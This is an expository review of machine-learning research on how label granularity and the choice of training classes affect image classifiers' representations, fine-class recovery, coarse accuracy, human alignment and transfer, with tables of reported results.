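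They then changed half of the training tasks so that every image counted as its own class. In these tasks, the network had to match a cropped or recoloured copy of an image to the original and distinguish it from the other images, including those with the same label. This training is self-supervised because it needs no human labels. The extra contrasts helped, but only 48.8% of the queries then had a neighbour from the correct class, and 43.3% had two or more from one training class.

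All the test classes in this experiment were devices, and none of the training classes were. This probably made the network's failures worse than they would be for, say, a new breed of dog. A search for neighbours also can't show whether information is missing, because it compares whole representations. A difference that takes up only a few dimensions may be present and still have almost no effect on which images are closest.

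### Lost or only unused

We can separate the two possibilities by testing the same network twice, first by comparing distances and then by fitting a new classifier with the fine labels. *Grafit* (Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2020) reports both tests for ImageNet, using a design from Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016). Huh and his co-authors grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 127 broader ones and trained a network on those. They then fitted a linear classifier with the original labels to see whether the network's features could separate classes it had never had to distinguish.

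In the first test, each new image took its fine label from a vote among the training images with the nearest representations. The network trained on 127 coarse labels got 54.7% of the images right, against 78.0% for one trained on all 1,000 labels. In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned a linear classifier with the fine labels, and the accuracies were 78.1% and 79.3%, respectively. Coarse training lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points when the researchers compared images by distance, but by about one point when they could use the fine labels to find the useful directions in the representations.

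The argument about a 20% ceiling also gives a limit here. If the representations had collapsed onto 127 points, no classifier using them could have labelled more than 127 of the 1,000 equally common classes correctly, or 12.7% of the images. Even the comparison by distance did more than four times as well, so most of the fine information on ImageNet seems to have survived coarse training but gone unused. This is an upper estimate, because the second test used the fine labels of a very large training set, and a classifier fitted to so many examples can use weak traces of a difference. With five labelled photographs of each breed, the result would probably be closer to that of the first test.

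### What decides how much survives

How well a network separates fine classes that share a label depends heavily on which classes are grouped together. Yang and colleagues also used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups of five. They trained a network on the 20 group labels and mapped its representations. In one vehicle group, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stood apart from them. In an invertebrate group, crabs and lobsters were mixed. When they merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups, the fine classes separated much better.

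Yang and colleagues explain this by saying that the network separates things that look different. But random merging also changes the contrasts in the training set. If bicycles and motorcycles land in different groups, the network has to learn to tell them apart, and what it learns remains available for every other task. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The maps are also weaker evidence than an accuracy figure, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can hide a difference that a linear classifier would find.

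Whether a network learns distinctions missing from its labels also depends on its architecture and training. In the experiments with merged CIFAR-10 classes, two families of network kept the smaller clusters, but a third, VGG, did not. The size of the training steps and of the penalty on large weights also affected the result. On CIFAR-100, an earlier group trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy on the 20 group labels and reached 54.2% on the fine classes by comparing distances. Touvron and colleagues reached 71.8% from the same labels, and attribute the improvement to their stronger training procedure.

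Changing how a network compares images can matter even more. ImageNet puts all commercial airplanes in one class, so a network trained on it never has to tell one airplane model from another. Doersch and colleagues tested this ability with only a few labelled examples of each model, and their prototypical network scored 51.6%. Another of their networks, trained on the same ImageNet labels, keeps separate features for each region of an image and matches corresponding parts, such as engines with engines. It scored 79.7%. Some of the gain came from a finer grid of regions, but a version with the usual grid still scored 70.9%. Small parts of an airplane resemble parts of many other objects, which may be why a network can learn to represent them well without being trained to distinguish airplane models.

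Researchers can also train a network to tell individual images apart. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2020) explains why this task works better together with coarse labels than alone. Training on coarse labels groups all the dogs together but gives the network no reason to separate the breeds. Telling every image from every other one separates the breeds, but it also preserves differences in lighting, pose and background, which can leave two poodles far apart. Xu and colleagues proved that if a network does both tasks well, the probability it gives to the correct fine class has a guaranteed minimum. Most of this guarantee remains if the network compares each image only with others that have the same coarse label, provided it already separates the coarse classes almost perfectly. The useful extra contrasts are therefore the ones within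 each coarse class.

Touvron and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet. Training with cross-entropy on the 127 coarse labels gave 54.7% in the comparison by distance, a task that used only individual images gave 41.7%, and combining the two gave 65.0%. The complete Grafit method reached 69.1% because it also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that requires an image to be close to some images with its label, but not all of them. An image of a poodle can then stay close to other poodle images without having to be close to images of beagles. The individual-image task pulls altered copies of the same photograph together and doesn't explicitly push different photographs apart, so a network can recover fine distinctions without an explicit contrast for each one.

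The labels still mattered after the extra task was added. Touvron and colleagues trained Grafit several times on photographs of 8,142 species, each time with labels from a different level of the biological classification, and then tested how often it could name the species by comparing distances.

| Labels used in training | Number of classes | Species named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.9% |
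| Kingdom | 6 | 20.4% |
| Phylum | 25 | 25.5% |
| Class | 57 | 30.8% |
| Order | 272 | 42.7% |
| Family | 1,118 | 51.2% |
| Genus | 4,401 | 61.9% |
| Species | 8,142 | 67.7% |

Labels for the six kingdoms improved on training without labels by less than five points, because the features that distinguish a plant from an animal do little to separate two species of butterfly. Genus labels came within six points of species labels, although the network never had to separate two species of the same genus. It had to tell each species from its relatives in neighbouring genera, and many of the features that do this probably vary within a genus too.

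## Whether finer labels change the coarse category

Suppose the engineer only needs a network that tells dogs from cars. The engineer could label every photograph "dog" or "car", or could train the network on finer labels, such as "poodle", "beagle" and "taxi", and then count any breed as "dog". The finer labels add contrasts that the task doesn't need, such as the one between poodles and beagles. Those contrasts might still improve the network's concept of a dog, or they might take up capacity that it needs for separating dogs from cars.

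Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, compared training on coarse and fine labels using pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in the size of the last layer. For sorting CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, training on the ten original classes raised test accuracy from 98.42% to 99.20%, removing about half of the errors. The gain was about 2 percentage points for telling dogs from cats, with five breeds of each as the fine labels, and 3.5 points for telling fruit from vegetables. On all three tasks, training on 40% of the photographs with fine labels gave better results than training on all of them with coarse labels.

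On the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, however, the two accuracies were 85.04% and 85.05%. Chen and colleagues suspect that finer labels help less when there are already many coarse classes. Counting contrasts partly supports this. A network that sorts animals from vehicles has to separate 24 of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, while one that sorts CIFAR-100 into its 20 groups already has to separate 4,750 of 4,950 pairs. But fine labels still raised accuracy by 2 percentage points when the researchers used only the ten animal groups of CIFAR-100, where the coarse labels already require separating 1,125 of 1,225 pairs. So the benefit must also depend on which contrasts the fine labels add.

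### What the extra labels add to the loss

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, split the fine loss into two parts. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to fine class $i$, and let $P_C$ be the sum of these probabilities over all the fine classes in the coarse class $C$. For an example whose correct fine class is $i$,

$$-\log p_i = -\log P_C + \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \in C,\; j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_i}\Bigr).$$

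The first term on the right is the loss for the coarse class. The second is an ordinary softmax loss computed over only the fine classes in $C$. If the network gives a poodle probabilities of 0.5 for "poodle", 0.3 for "beagle" and 0.2 for all the cars together, the fine loss is 0.69. Of this, 0.22 comes from confusing dogs with cars and 0.47 from confusing the two breeds.

Fine labels keep every contrast that the coarse labels require and add new ones within each coarse class, such as those between breeds of dog. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the new contrasts would not change the coarse answer, because the true probabilities of the breeds add up to the true probability of "dog". Any effect on coarse accuracy must come from limited data, a network too small for the task, or the path the optimiser takes.

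### Why rare features may need their own labels

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, look for the explanation in the path the optimiser takes during training. Their simplified model of photographs has two coarse classes, say dogs and cats, each with $k$ equally common breeds. A photograph consists of many patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. In a photograph of a dog, some patches show a feature that all dogs share, such as the shape of the ears. About as many show a feature of one breed, such as a poodle's curly coat, and the rest contain only noise.

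Hong and colleagues call such a photograph an easy sample. In a hard sample, noise replaces the common feature, one patch contains unusually strong noise, and a few other patches contain a faint trace of the other class's common feature. A close-up of a poodle's coat would be a hard sample if something in the background looked vaguely like a cat's ear.

The network in the theory has two layers. Each unit in the first layer compares its weights with every patch and produces an output only if the match is strong enough. The logit of a class is the sum of the outputs of that class's units. The weights start out random, so each feature happens to activate a few units, and the network initially responds about equally strongly to every feature.

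Coarse labels upset this balance. Every photograph of a dog strengthens the units that respond to the common dog feature, but only one in $k$ strengthens the units that respond to the curly coat. The common units therefore grow about $k$ times as fast. Once they are strong enough for the network to label all the training photographs confidently, the gradient shrinks for every unit, leaving the response to the curly coat about $k$ times weaker than the response to the ears. The network then labels new easy samples correctly, but its labels for hard samples depend mostly on the noise and the misleading trace. Hong and colleagues proved that its error rate on hard samples stays above a fixed level for any practical length of training.

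If the labels name the breeds, "poodle" has its own logit and units. Every poodle photograph shows both the ears and the coat, so the units for both features grow at about the same rate. With 100 breeds, for example, the curly coat appears in 1% of the dog photographs but in all of the poodle photographs. The network's coarse answer is the category of the breed with the highest logit, and its error rate tends to zero on both easy and hard samples as $d$ grows.

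Hong and colleagues call learning only the common feature a shortcut, but it differs from relying on snow to recognise wolves. The ears do show that the animal is a dog, and relying on them causes errors only when they are out of view.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that all features are equally strong and uncorrelated, and that classes share no units, whereas in a real network every class uses the same earlier layers. It also assumes that the fine labels contain no errors and that each breed's feature is evidence for the right coarse class. The training set contains only easy samples, which Hong and colleagues concede exaggerates the effect. A real collection would contain some close-ups of poodles' coats, and a network trained on coarse labels could learn from those.

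### Pretraining on finer labels

To test the practical claim, Hong and colleagues used ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 12.7 million training images and 21,843 labels. They took broader labels for the same images from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They trained a separate vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional network, on the labels from each of several levels of the hierarchy. They then fine-tuned each model on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and separately on whether the image showed a living thing.

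| Classes in pretraining | Accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet classes | Error on "living thing" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (living or not) | – | 7.90% |
| 38 | 72.75% | 7.55% |
| 160 | 75.53% | 7.31% |
| 519 | 77.53% | 6.97% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% | 6.70% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% | 6.76% |
| 21,843 | 82.51% | 6.56% |

Most of the rise in the middle column comes from levels with fewer than 1,000 classes, so it is weaker evidence for fine labels than it looks. Those rows repeat the earlier test by Huh and his co-authors, in which a network trained on coarse labels had to learn finer ones. Accuracy rises by 2.3 points across the last three rows, the only ones with more classes in pretraining than in the final task. The 1,000 final classes also come from the same larger collection, so the finest labels largely contain the answers to the final task.

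The number of labels still seems to matter more than the number of images here. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, an earlier version of the paper, that pretraining on ImageNet-21k with about 1,000 classes hardly improved on training with the smaller ImageNet alone, although ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images.

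The "living thing" column is a better test of the coarse category, because every level of labels is finer than the distinction between living and non-living things. Training on the finest labels removed about a sixth of the errors. Hong and colleagues trained only one network per level, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

More labels did not always help. In another experiment, networks sorted photographs of plants, animals and other organisms from the iNaturalist collection into 11 broad groups. A network pretrained on those 11 labels had an error of 5.25%, and one pretrained on 1,103 biological categories had an error of 4.79%. Using 6,485 categories instead of 1,103 made almost no difference. Hong and colleagues then replaced the biological categories with clusters of similar images found by a program. Clusters within each of the 11 groups gave an error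 of 5.14% at best, and clusters that could cut across the groups gave 5.42%. Random labels were worst, with errors of at least 6.1%. No visible feature predicts a random label, so a network can learn to distinguish such labels only by memorising images.

Splitting each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into clusters didn't help either, which Hong and colleagues attribute to too few images per cluster. The results of all these experiments agree with the theory. But Hong and colleagues report the error over all test images, so the results don't show that the improvement came from images that lacked the common features.

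### When the extra contrasts get in the way

Pirovano and colleagues found many cases in which fine labels did harm. Most of their networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 60 units. They took eight classes from each of four image collections and merged them into two coarse classes of four. They compared a network trained on the eight labels with one trained on the two, adding up the eight-label network's probabilities within each coarse class.

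On all four collections, fine labels gave higher accuracy than coarse labels when there were few training images, but lower accuracy when there were many. Adding hidden units favoured the fine labels. The outcome therefore depended largely on the number of adjustable parameters per training image, although the point at which coarse labels became better varied between collections. The same change occurred as the training set grew in a task without images, predicting forest type from map data.

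The accuracy on the training images suggests a reason. With few images, both networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, but the one with fine labels did better on new images. Many solutions fit a small training set, and the within-class part of the loss favours those that also separate the fine classes. With many images, the network with fine labels got the coarse category wrong even for some of its training images. A network with ten hidden units probably can't draw all the boundaries well, and some of the boundaries it draws don't help with the coarse task.

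Pirovano and colleagues call this second problem boundary redundancy, meaning the extent to which fine labels require boundaries that the coarse task doesn't need. They illustrated it with the cats, dogs, cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. If the coarse task is to separate animals from vehicles, redundancy is high, because fine labels also require the network to separate cats from dogs and cars from trucks. If cats and trucks instead form one coarse class, and dogs and cars the other, the coarse task itself requires both of those difficult boundaries. Fine labels then add only the easy boundaries between cats and trucks and between dogs and cars.

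In networks with 30 hidden units, fine labels did not improve the separation of animals from vehicles at any training set size, but they always helped with the mixed classes. In a third grouping, which the researchers judged to have intermediate redundancy, fine labels helped only when the training set was small.

Regrouping the classes changes both the redundancy and the difficulty of the coarse task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. Pirovano and colleagues therefore made an artificial dataset in which only the fine labels change. Its points lie on eight concentric circles, and the coarse label alternates between A and B from one circle to the next. In the simplest version, each circle is its own fine class. Any boundary between neighbouring circles then also separates A from B, and the redundancy is zero. To raise the redundancy, the researchers gave some points on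 each circle the fine label of another circle in the same coarse class. Relabelling 30% of the points on every circle gives a redundancy of 0.3.

The network's coarse accuracy fell as the fine labels it learned from became more mixed. With zero redundancy, fine labels helped when data were scarce and never did worse than coarse ones. With high redundancy, fine labels helped when the training set was small but hurt as it grew. Every version had the same kind of points and the same coarse labels, so this is the clearest evidence that the choice of fine classes matters, not just their number.

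For real images, Pirovano and colleagues could not find a general definition of boundary redundancy that they could compute from a dataset, and they judged the CIFAR-10 groupings by intuition. As a substitute, they grouped eight classes of clothing in many ways and measured how well a linear classifier did on each coarse task. Fine labels tended to help less on tasks where the linear classifier did better, with a correlation of −0.62. This fits the idea, but it could also mean that easy tasks leave less room for improvement.

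Pirovano and colleagues' result for animals and vehicles seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that fine labels halved the errors. The two groups used different numbers of classes and very different networks. A hidden layer of 30 units has about 92,000 weights for CIFAR-10 images, while the network used by Chen and colleagues had 11.1 million parameters, or about 220 per training image. If the trend from the small networks continues, having more parameters per image should favour fine labels. But when Pirovano and colleagues tried AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network, the trend reversed at very high numbers of parameters per image, which they can't yet explain, so we can't predict how a large modern network will behave from the small ones.

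The difference between a boundary and a feature may explain more of the disagreement. A network that learns to separate cats from dogs may need to respond to muzzles and ears, and these features could identify an animal whose legs are out of view, even though the boundary between cats and dogs doesn't itself help tell animals from vehicles. Hong and colleagues describe this benefit. A network with thousands of units has room for such features, but in one with 30 units, each unit that responds to the muzzle leaves one fewer for the main task.

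### Broad classes and human similarity

A concept could also be better because it is closer to ours. People think of a poodle and a beagle as much more alike than a poodle and a taxi, but a network trained on 1,000 classes is not directly trained to represent them that way. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, tested whether broader labels would help. They trained one network on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and another on 308 everyday categories that cover the same images, such as "dog" in place of the breeds. They compared the networks' representations of 120 images with people's ratings of how similar each pair was. Representations from the network trained on everyday categories accounted for 57% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 38% for the network trained on the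 1,000 classes. However, Peterson and colleagues note that a different network trained only on fine labels had previously reached about 57%, so the size of the gap may depend on the network.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, reduced the number of classes much further, to between 2 and 64. To create the labels, they ran all the ImageNet images through an existing network and found the principal components of its representation, the directions along which the images vary most. They split the images at the median of the first component to get two classes, and splitting at the median of each further component doubled the number. When the existing network was CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, the first component separated natural objects from manufactured ones.

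The researchers then trained networks from scratch on these labels. For comparison, they trained the same design on the original 1,000 classes, with the same images and settings. To measure how closely a network matched the brain, they calculated how different its activations were for every pair of test images, and did the same with brain responses to those images. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences, so it is higher when pairs of images that produce similar activations in the network also produce similar responses in the brain.

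The brain data came from scans of eight people and electrodes in two monkeys. For the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes scored at least as high as the 1,000-class network. For early visual areas, training of any kind made little difference.

The advantage was larger for human judgements. Mehta and Bonner used 4.7 million judgements from about 12,000 people, who saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. Networks trained on eight classes matched these judgements better than the 1,000-class network. The eight-class network based on CLIP also scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP itself, although the researchers did not test those differences statistically. Training with coarse labels on only 10,000 images, about 1% of the total, still gave a higher score than training with 1,000 classes on the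 full set. The researchers repeated the main comparison with three larger network designs, using one training run for each condition, and found the same pattern.

Using only a few classes was not enough by itself to make networks match the higher visual areas well. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by the principal components of their raw pixels, the classes reflected properties such as brightness and colour layout. Networks trained on these classes matched those areas less well than a network with random weights. A network trained to separate dark images from light ones does learn something, but not what makes a dog more like a wolf than like a car.

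### Where the coarse labels came from

One objection is that the coarse labels came from networks that had learned finer distinctions. CLIP learned from a vast number of captions, many of which mention specific kinds of object, and AlexNet, another source of the labels, learned from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A choice between eight classes carries at most three bits of information about an image, but Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that this doesn't limit the knowledge used to decide where the classes divide. The new networks might therefore be benefiting indirectly from fine contrasts.

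To test this, the researchers made eight classes from three simple questions: whether an object is natural or manufactured, whether it fits in a hand, and whether it belongs indoors or outdoors. A language model answered the questions for each ImageNet class, and the researchers checked and corrected its answers. The network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on the human brain scans and exceeded it on similarity judgements. It scored slightly lower than the network trained on eight classes from CLIP.

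The handmade classes show that the result doesn't require labels from a pretrained representation. But Mehta and Bonner picked the three questions because earlier studies had found that the same distinctions organise the visual areas of the brain, so they chose the classes partly with the expected result in mind.

WordNet offers a fairer comparison, since nobody designed it to match brain scans. Networks trained on labels from its hierarchy matched human similarity judgements better than the 1,000-class network did once they had 10 classes, but they needed 57 classes to match brain scans better. The finding about human judgements therefore holds up well without relying on a pretrained network, while whether eight classes are enough to match brain scans depends on which eight are used. Each set of WordNet labels had only one training run.

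### Better by which measure

The score that Mehta and Bonner used compares whole representations and gives every pair of objects the same weight. In a varied collection, most pairs contain two different kinds of object, such as a gorilla and an engine. A network can therefore score well by keeping animals, food and vehicles apart, even if it poorly represents the differences within each kind. Training on a few broad classes pulls the members of each class together, which is close to what the score rewards.

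Mehta and Bonner also tried a measure in which a linear model can reweight the network's features before predicting the brain responses. On this measure, coarse networks trained with 8 or more classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and the one with 32 classes matched it. The experiments on ImageNet breeds showed a similar difference between comparing distances and fitting a new classifier. The 1,000-class network seems to hold much of the same information as the coarse networks, but in a form that contributes less to the overall distances.

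Pirovano and colleagues measured how often a network's own boundary puts new images in the right coarse class. Hong and colleagues also measured accuracy, but only after further training on the coarse task, so their result depends on what the earlier training made easy to learn. Their theory predicts that finer labels help on hard samples but not on easy ones.

In one experiment, Hong and colleagues compared a network pretrained on 21,843 classes with one pretrained only to tell living things from everything else. With a linear probe for that distinction, the network with fine labels reached 87.5% accuracy and the one with two labels reached 91.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned all the layers, the network with fine labels did better, with a best accuracy of 93.4% against 92.1%.

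A likely reason is that training with two labels requires the network to put all living things on the same side of one flat boundary, while training with 21,843 labels does not. With the finer labels, the network can put poodles, oaks and mushrooms in separate regions and still classify each of them correctly. Its frozen representation therefore separated living things from everything else less cleanly, but it had also learned features that made this distinction more accurate after fine-tuning.

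## Which other classes are in the training set

Naming the breeds adds contrasts within the dog class. The engineer can also change the contrasts between dogs and other classes by adding wolves, removing cars or swapping one class for another. Some researchers have done this while keeping the representation fixed, which shows how the other classes affect the boundary. Others have retrained the whole network, but most also changed the number or kind of images.

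### The same class among near and far neighbours

Sasli and Coughlin (2026), in *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, studied classifiers that must learn newly discovered kinds of event. An observatory, for example, may run a classifier on its incoming signals and ask experts to label a few that look unfamiliar. The observatory then retrains the classifier with the unfamiliar kind as an extra class. Experts' time is expensive, so it matters how many labelled examples the new class needs.

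The researchers hid one class of a labelled collection, trained a classifier on other classes, and then added back a few members of the hidden class. One collection, Gravity Spy, contains 22 kinds of glitch in data from the gravitational-wave detector LIGO. They tested 21 of these kinds as the target class, each in two sets of six classes. Both sets contained the same labelled examples of the target and the same two background classes. The other three classes were the target's nearest neighbours in one set and the classes farthest from it in the other. Every background class had the same number of training examples.

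The study measured how near two classes were by taking the distance between their means along the direction that linear discriminant analysis uses to separate them, and dividing it by the spread of the classes.

The classifier gives every event a probability of belonging to the new class, and the event counts as recognised if that probability is above a threshold. A low threshold would catch almost every member of the class, but also many events of other kinds. Sasli and Coughlin set each threshold so that 1% of held-out events from the known classes exceeded it, and measured recognition as the share of held-out members of the new class above it. Without this fixed false-alarm rate, a classifier could seem to learn a class faster just by accepting more events of every kind.

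The median class needed 4.3 labelled examples to reach 80% recognition with near neighbours, but only 1.6 with far neighbours. The fractions come from interpolating between the numbers of examples tested. Far neighbours lowered the requirement for 18 of the 21 classes, raised it for two and made no difference for one. Most classes also needed fewer examples with far neighbours in each of four repetitions.

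A second experiment used CIFAR-100, where each class has four siblings in its group. The researchers trained a classifier on up to 40 labelled examples of a target class, along with five background classes and either the target's four siblings or four classes from other groups. For 99 of the 100 targets, the best recognition it reached was higher with the unrelated classes than with the siblings.

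### A harder task with the same features

The representation was fixed in both experiments. The Gravity Spy classifier was a set of decision trees that used 984 numbers computed in advance from images of each signal. The CIFAR-100 classifier was a linear model fitted to the output of a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. The neighbouring classes could therefore affect where each classifier drew its boundary and how heavily it relied on each existing feature, but they could not make it learn new features.

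In the earlier example with dogs, cars and wolves, the choice of the other class has a large effect even though the features are fixed. Suppose a classifier uses the exact Gaussian clouds and is set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. It recognises about 96% of dogs if the only other class is cars, but about 37% if the only other class is wolves. More labelled dogs would not help, because the clouds of dogs and wolves overlap too much on the two features.

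Near neighbours also make the test harder by raising the threshold. The threshold is based on the known classes, including the near neighbours, whose members often get a high probability of belonging to the new class. Sasli and Coughlin therefore repeated the Gravity Spy comparison with thresholds based only on the two background classes that both sets shared. After five labelled examples, recognition was still higher among far neighbours for 16 classes and lower for three, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole effect.

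The increase in distance when far neighbours replaced near ones had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the number of labelled examples saved.

A class that is easy to learn when the other classes are very different from it may also have a looser boundary, like the truck class of the network trained without automobiles. The recognition score wouldn't show this, because that version of the test leaves the similar kinds of glitch out of the known classes.

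The choice of examples within the new class matters too. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked the members of the hidden class by an anomaly score, which measures how poorly an event fits the known classes. After ten labelled examples, recognition on Gravity Spy was 17 percentage points lower when the examples were the highest-ranked members than when they were chosen at random. The researchers suggest that the classifier would easily recognise the highest-ranked members anyway. If those members also lie far from the known classes, they provide little information about the boundary between the new class and its neighbours.

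### When the choice of classes seems not to matter

Researchers have to train the whole network to find out whether other classes change the features. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* and found that the choice of classes made surprisingly little difference. They pretrained several network designs on different versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned each network to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

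The researchers tested the networks on photographs from the same cameras as the fine-tuning data and on photographs from other cameras, where the backgrounds and lighting differ. Networks that do better on familiar cameras usually do better on new ones too, and the two scores fall roughly on a straight line. The researchers used the height of this line to compare pretraining data. A higher line means networks with the same score on familiar cameras do better on new ones, which they call effective robustness. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had a much higher line than networks with no pretraining.

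In the first comparison, the researchers kept all the ImageNet images but merged their labels into broader classes, using the WordNet hierarchy.

| Classes in pretraining | Robustness on new cameras |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest |
| 232 | Slightly lower |
| 85 | About the same as with 232 |
| 37 | About the same as with 232 |
| 17 | Noticeably lower again |
| 5 | Still well above no pretraining |

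Merging labels removes contrasts but leaves every image in the training set, and the experiments with merged CIFAR-10 classes showed that a network can keep distinctions its labels don't require. The table is therefore evidence that many explicit contrasts are unnecessary for this kind of robustness, but it doesn't show what would happen if whole classes were removed from the training set.

In the second comparison, which did leave classes out, Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained one set of networks only on animals and another only on inanimate objects, with about 600,000 images each. The final task contained only animals, yet the two sets of networks were about equally robust, although pretraining on animals gave slightly higher scores overall. A few of the object photographs also showed an animal, but only 1.1% of images in a sample relabelled by experts had both kinds of label.

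Finally, the researchers fixed the total number of images and varied the number of classes they came from. A set of 60,000 images, for example, could contain 600 images from each of 100 random classes, or fewer images from each of more classes. Using four times as many classes made no difference to robustness, and a version with 300,000 images gave the same result. This is stronger evidence against the importance of confusable classes than the comparison of animals with objects, because the animal and object collections both contain many similar classes, while a smaller random selection leaves out the most similar classes for many of those it includes.

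The number of images mattered more. Pretraining on 25,000 images already improved robustness noticeably, while pretraining on 5,000 gave about the same result as no pretraining.

### What fine-tuning can hide

Ramanujan and colleagues measured robustness only after fine-tuning on about 130,000 labelled photographs. Those photographs supplied contrasts between 182 species, including any contrasts the object networks had missed in pretraining. Fine-tuning normally changes all the layers, so two networks could start with different features and end up with similar ones. Equal robustness after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the pretrained representations were equally good.

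The measure can also miss an improvement if better features raise a network's scores on familiar and new cameras together, because the network then moves along the line instead of above it. Ramanujan and colleagues acknowledge that a change in pretraining can affect average performance without affecting effective robustness. The small advantage of the animal networks may be an example.

Freezing some layers during fine-tuning can show which ones need to change for new classes. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* describes an earlier experiment that transferred networks between the natural and man-made classes of ImageNet. Freezing the first layer did not reduce accuracy, but freezing later layers reduced it substantially. The first layer therefore seems to suit both kinds of class, while later layers seem to depend more on the training classes. The comparison of pretraining with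 2 and 21,843 labels also showed that results can depend on whether layers are frozen, because the ranking of the two networks reversed between the linear probe and fine-tuning.

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros removed every ImageNet class that matched one of the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL, a collection of photographs used to test whether networks can locate objects. This left 771 of the 1,000 classes. A network trained on these and then fine-tuned on PASCAL had an average precision of 57.8, compared with 58.3 for one trained on all 1,000.

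Huh and colleagues then asked whether training on additional classes helps a network distinguish the classes it already has. They divided ImageNet into two parts, A and B, and trained one network on A and another on both parts. They fitted a new last layer to the second network so that it chose only among the classes in A, and compared the two networks. They also did the reverse, with B as the test.

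When the classes were divided into two parts at random, adding the second part to the training set improved accuracy. A random division puts many close relatives in different parts, so training on poodles could help a network recognise huskies. Adding the second part lowered accuracy when the division kept most related classes together, with mostly objects in one part and living things in the other. The number of added classes was the same in both cases, so the benefit depended on which classes were added and not just on how many images the network saw.

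With much longer training of all the layers, the object classes also benefited from pretraining on living things, but the living-thing classes still gained nothing from pretraining on objects. Huh and colleagues used only AlexNet, so newer networks may behave differently.

These results fit with the Gravity Spy experiment, where near neighbours made the new class harder to learn. Those near neighbours remained possible answers during the test, whereas Huh and colleagues removed the additional classes from the list of answers before testing. Training on poodles could therefore improve the features for recognising huskies without letting the classifier mistake a husky for a poodle in the test.

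### Removing classes from the pretraining data

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, estimated how each ImageNet class affects transfer to other tasks. They argue that removing one class at a time would reveal little, because ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds and losing one hardly matters. Instead, they trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of the classes, then froze each network's representation and fitted a new last layer for a target task such as CIFAR-10.

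They defined the influence of a source class $C$ on a target image $t$ as

$$\text{Infl}(C \to t) = \mathbb{E}[f(t; S) \mid C \in S] - \mathbb{E}[f(t; S) \mid C \notin S],$$

where $S$ is the set of classes in pretraining and $f(t; S)$ is the probability that the final classifier gives to the correct label of $t$. The first term is the average over networks that had seen the class, and the second is the average over those that had not. If the probability for a picture of a frog averages 0.80 with tree frogs in pretraining and 0.75 without them, the influence is 0.05. Choosing the classes at random makes the other classes about the same on both sides of the comparison.

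The most helpful classes were usually close matches to the target classes. Tailed frogs and sorrel horses were among the most helpful for CIFAR-10, which has classes for frogs and horses. Bookshops and jigsaw puzzles were harmful. Jain and colleagues then removed the most harmful classes, trained new networks and measured their accuracy. For comparison, they trained networks only on the ImageNet classes directly above or below a target class in WordNet.

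| Target task | All 1,000 classes | Harmful classes removed | Only related classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Bird species | 38.4% | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Models of car | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |

Removing harmful classes raised accuracy on ten of the eleven target tasks, although some gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The reported gains are also slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues tried removing different numbers of classes and reported the best result for each task. The gains on pets and CIFAR-10 are much too large to be explained by this selection. Extra data cannot explain them either, because removing classes left fewer images to train on.

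On pets, training only on related classes worked almost as well as the best selection, but it did badly on most other tasks. ImageNet covers dog breeds in unusual detail, so the classes related to pets include many that are hard to tell apart. The other tasks may have had too few related classes, or too few images of them.

Closely related classes can also cause mistakes. One CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog often got the label "horse". The sorrel horse class had a strong negative influence on this photograph, and removing that class made the final classifier label it correctly more often. The network may have learned a feature for horses that also responded to this dog.

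To test how general this was, they removed 14 classes one at a time and retrained 20 times without each. They then looked at 26 class-image pairs for which they had estimated a strong negative influence. Removing the class made correct answers more frequent in 16 pairs and less frequent in nine. This is a weak result, because the pairs were chosen on the expectation that removing the class would help. It suggests that the estimates are less reliable for a single image than for a whole task.

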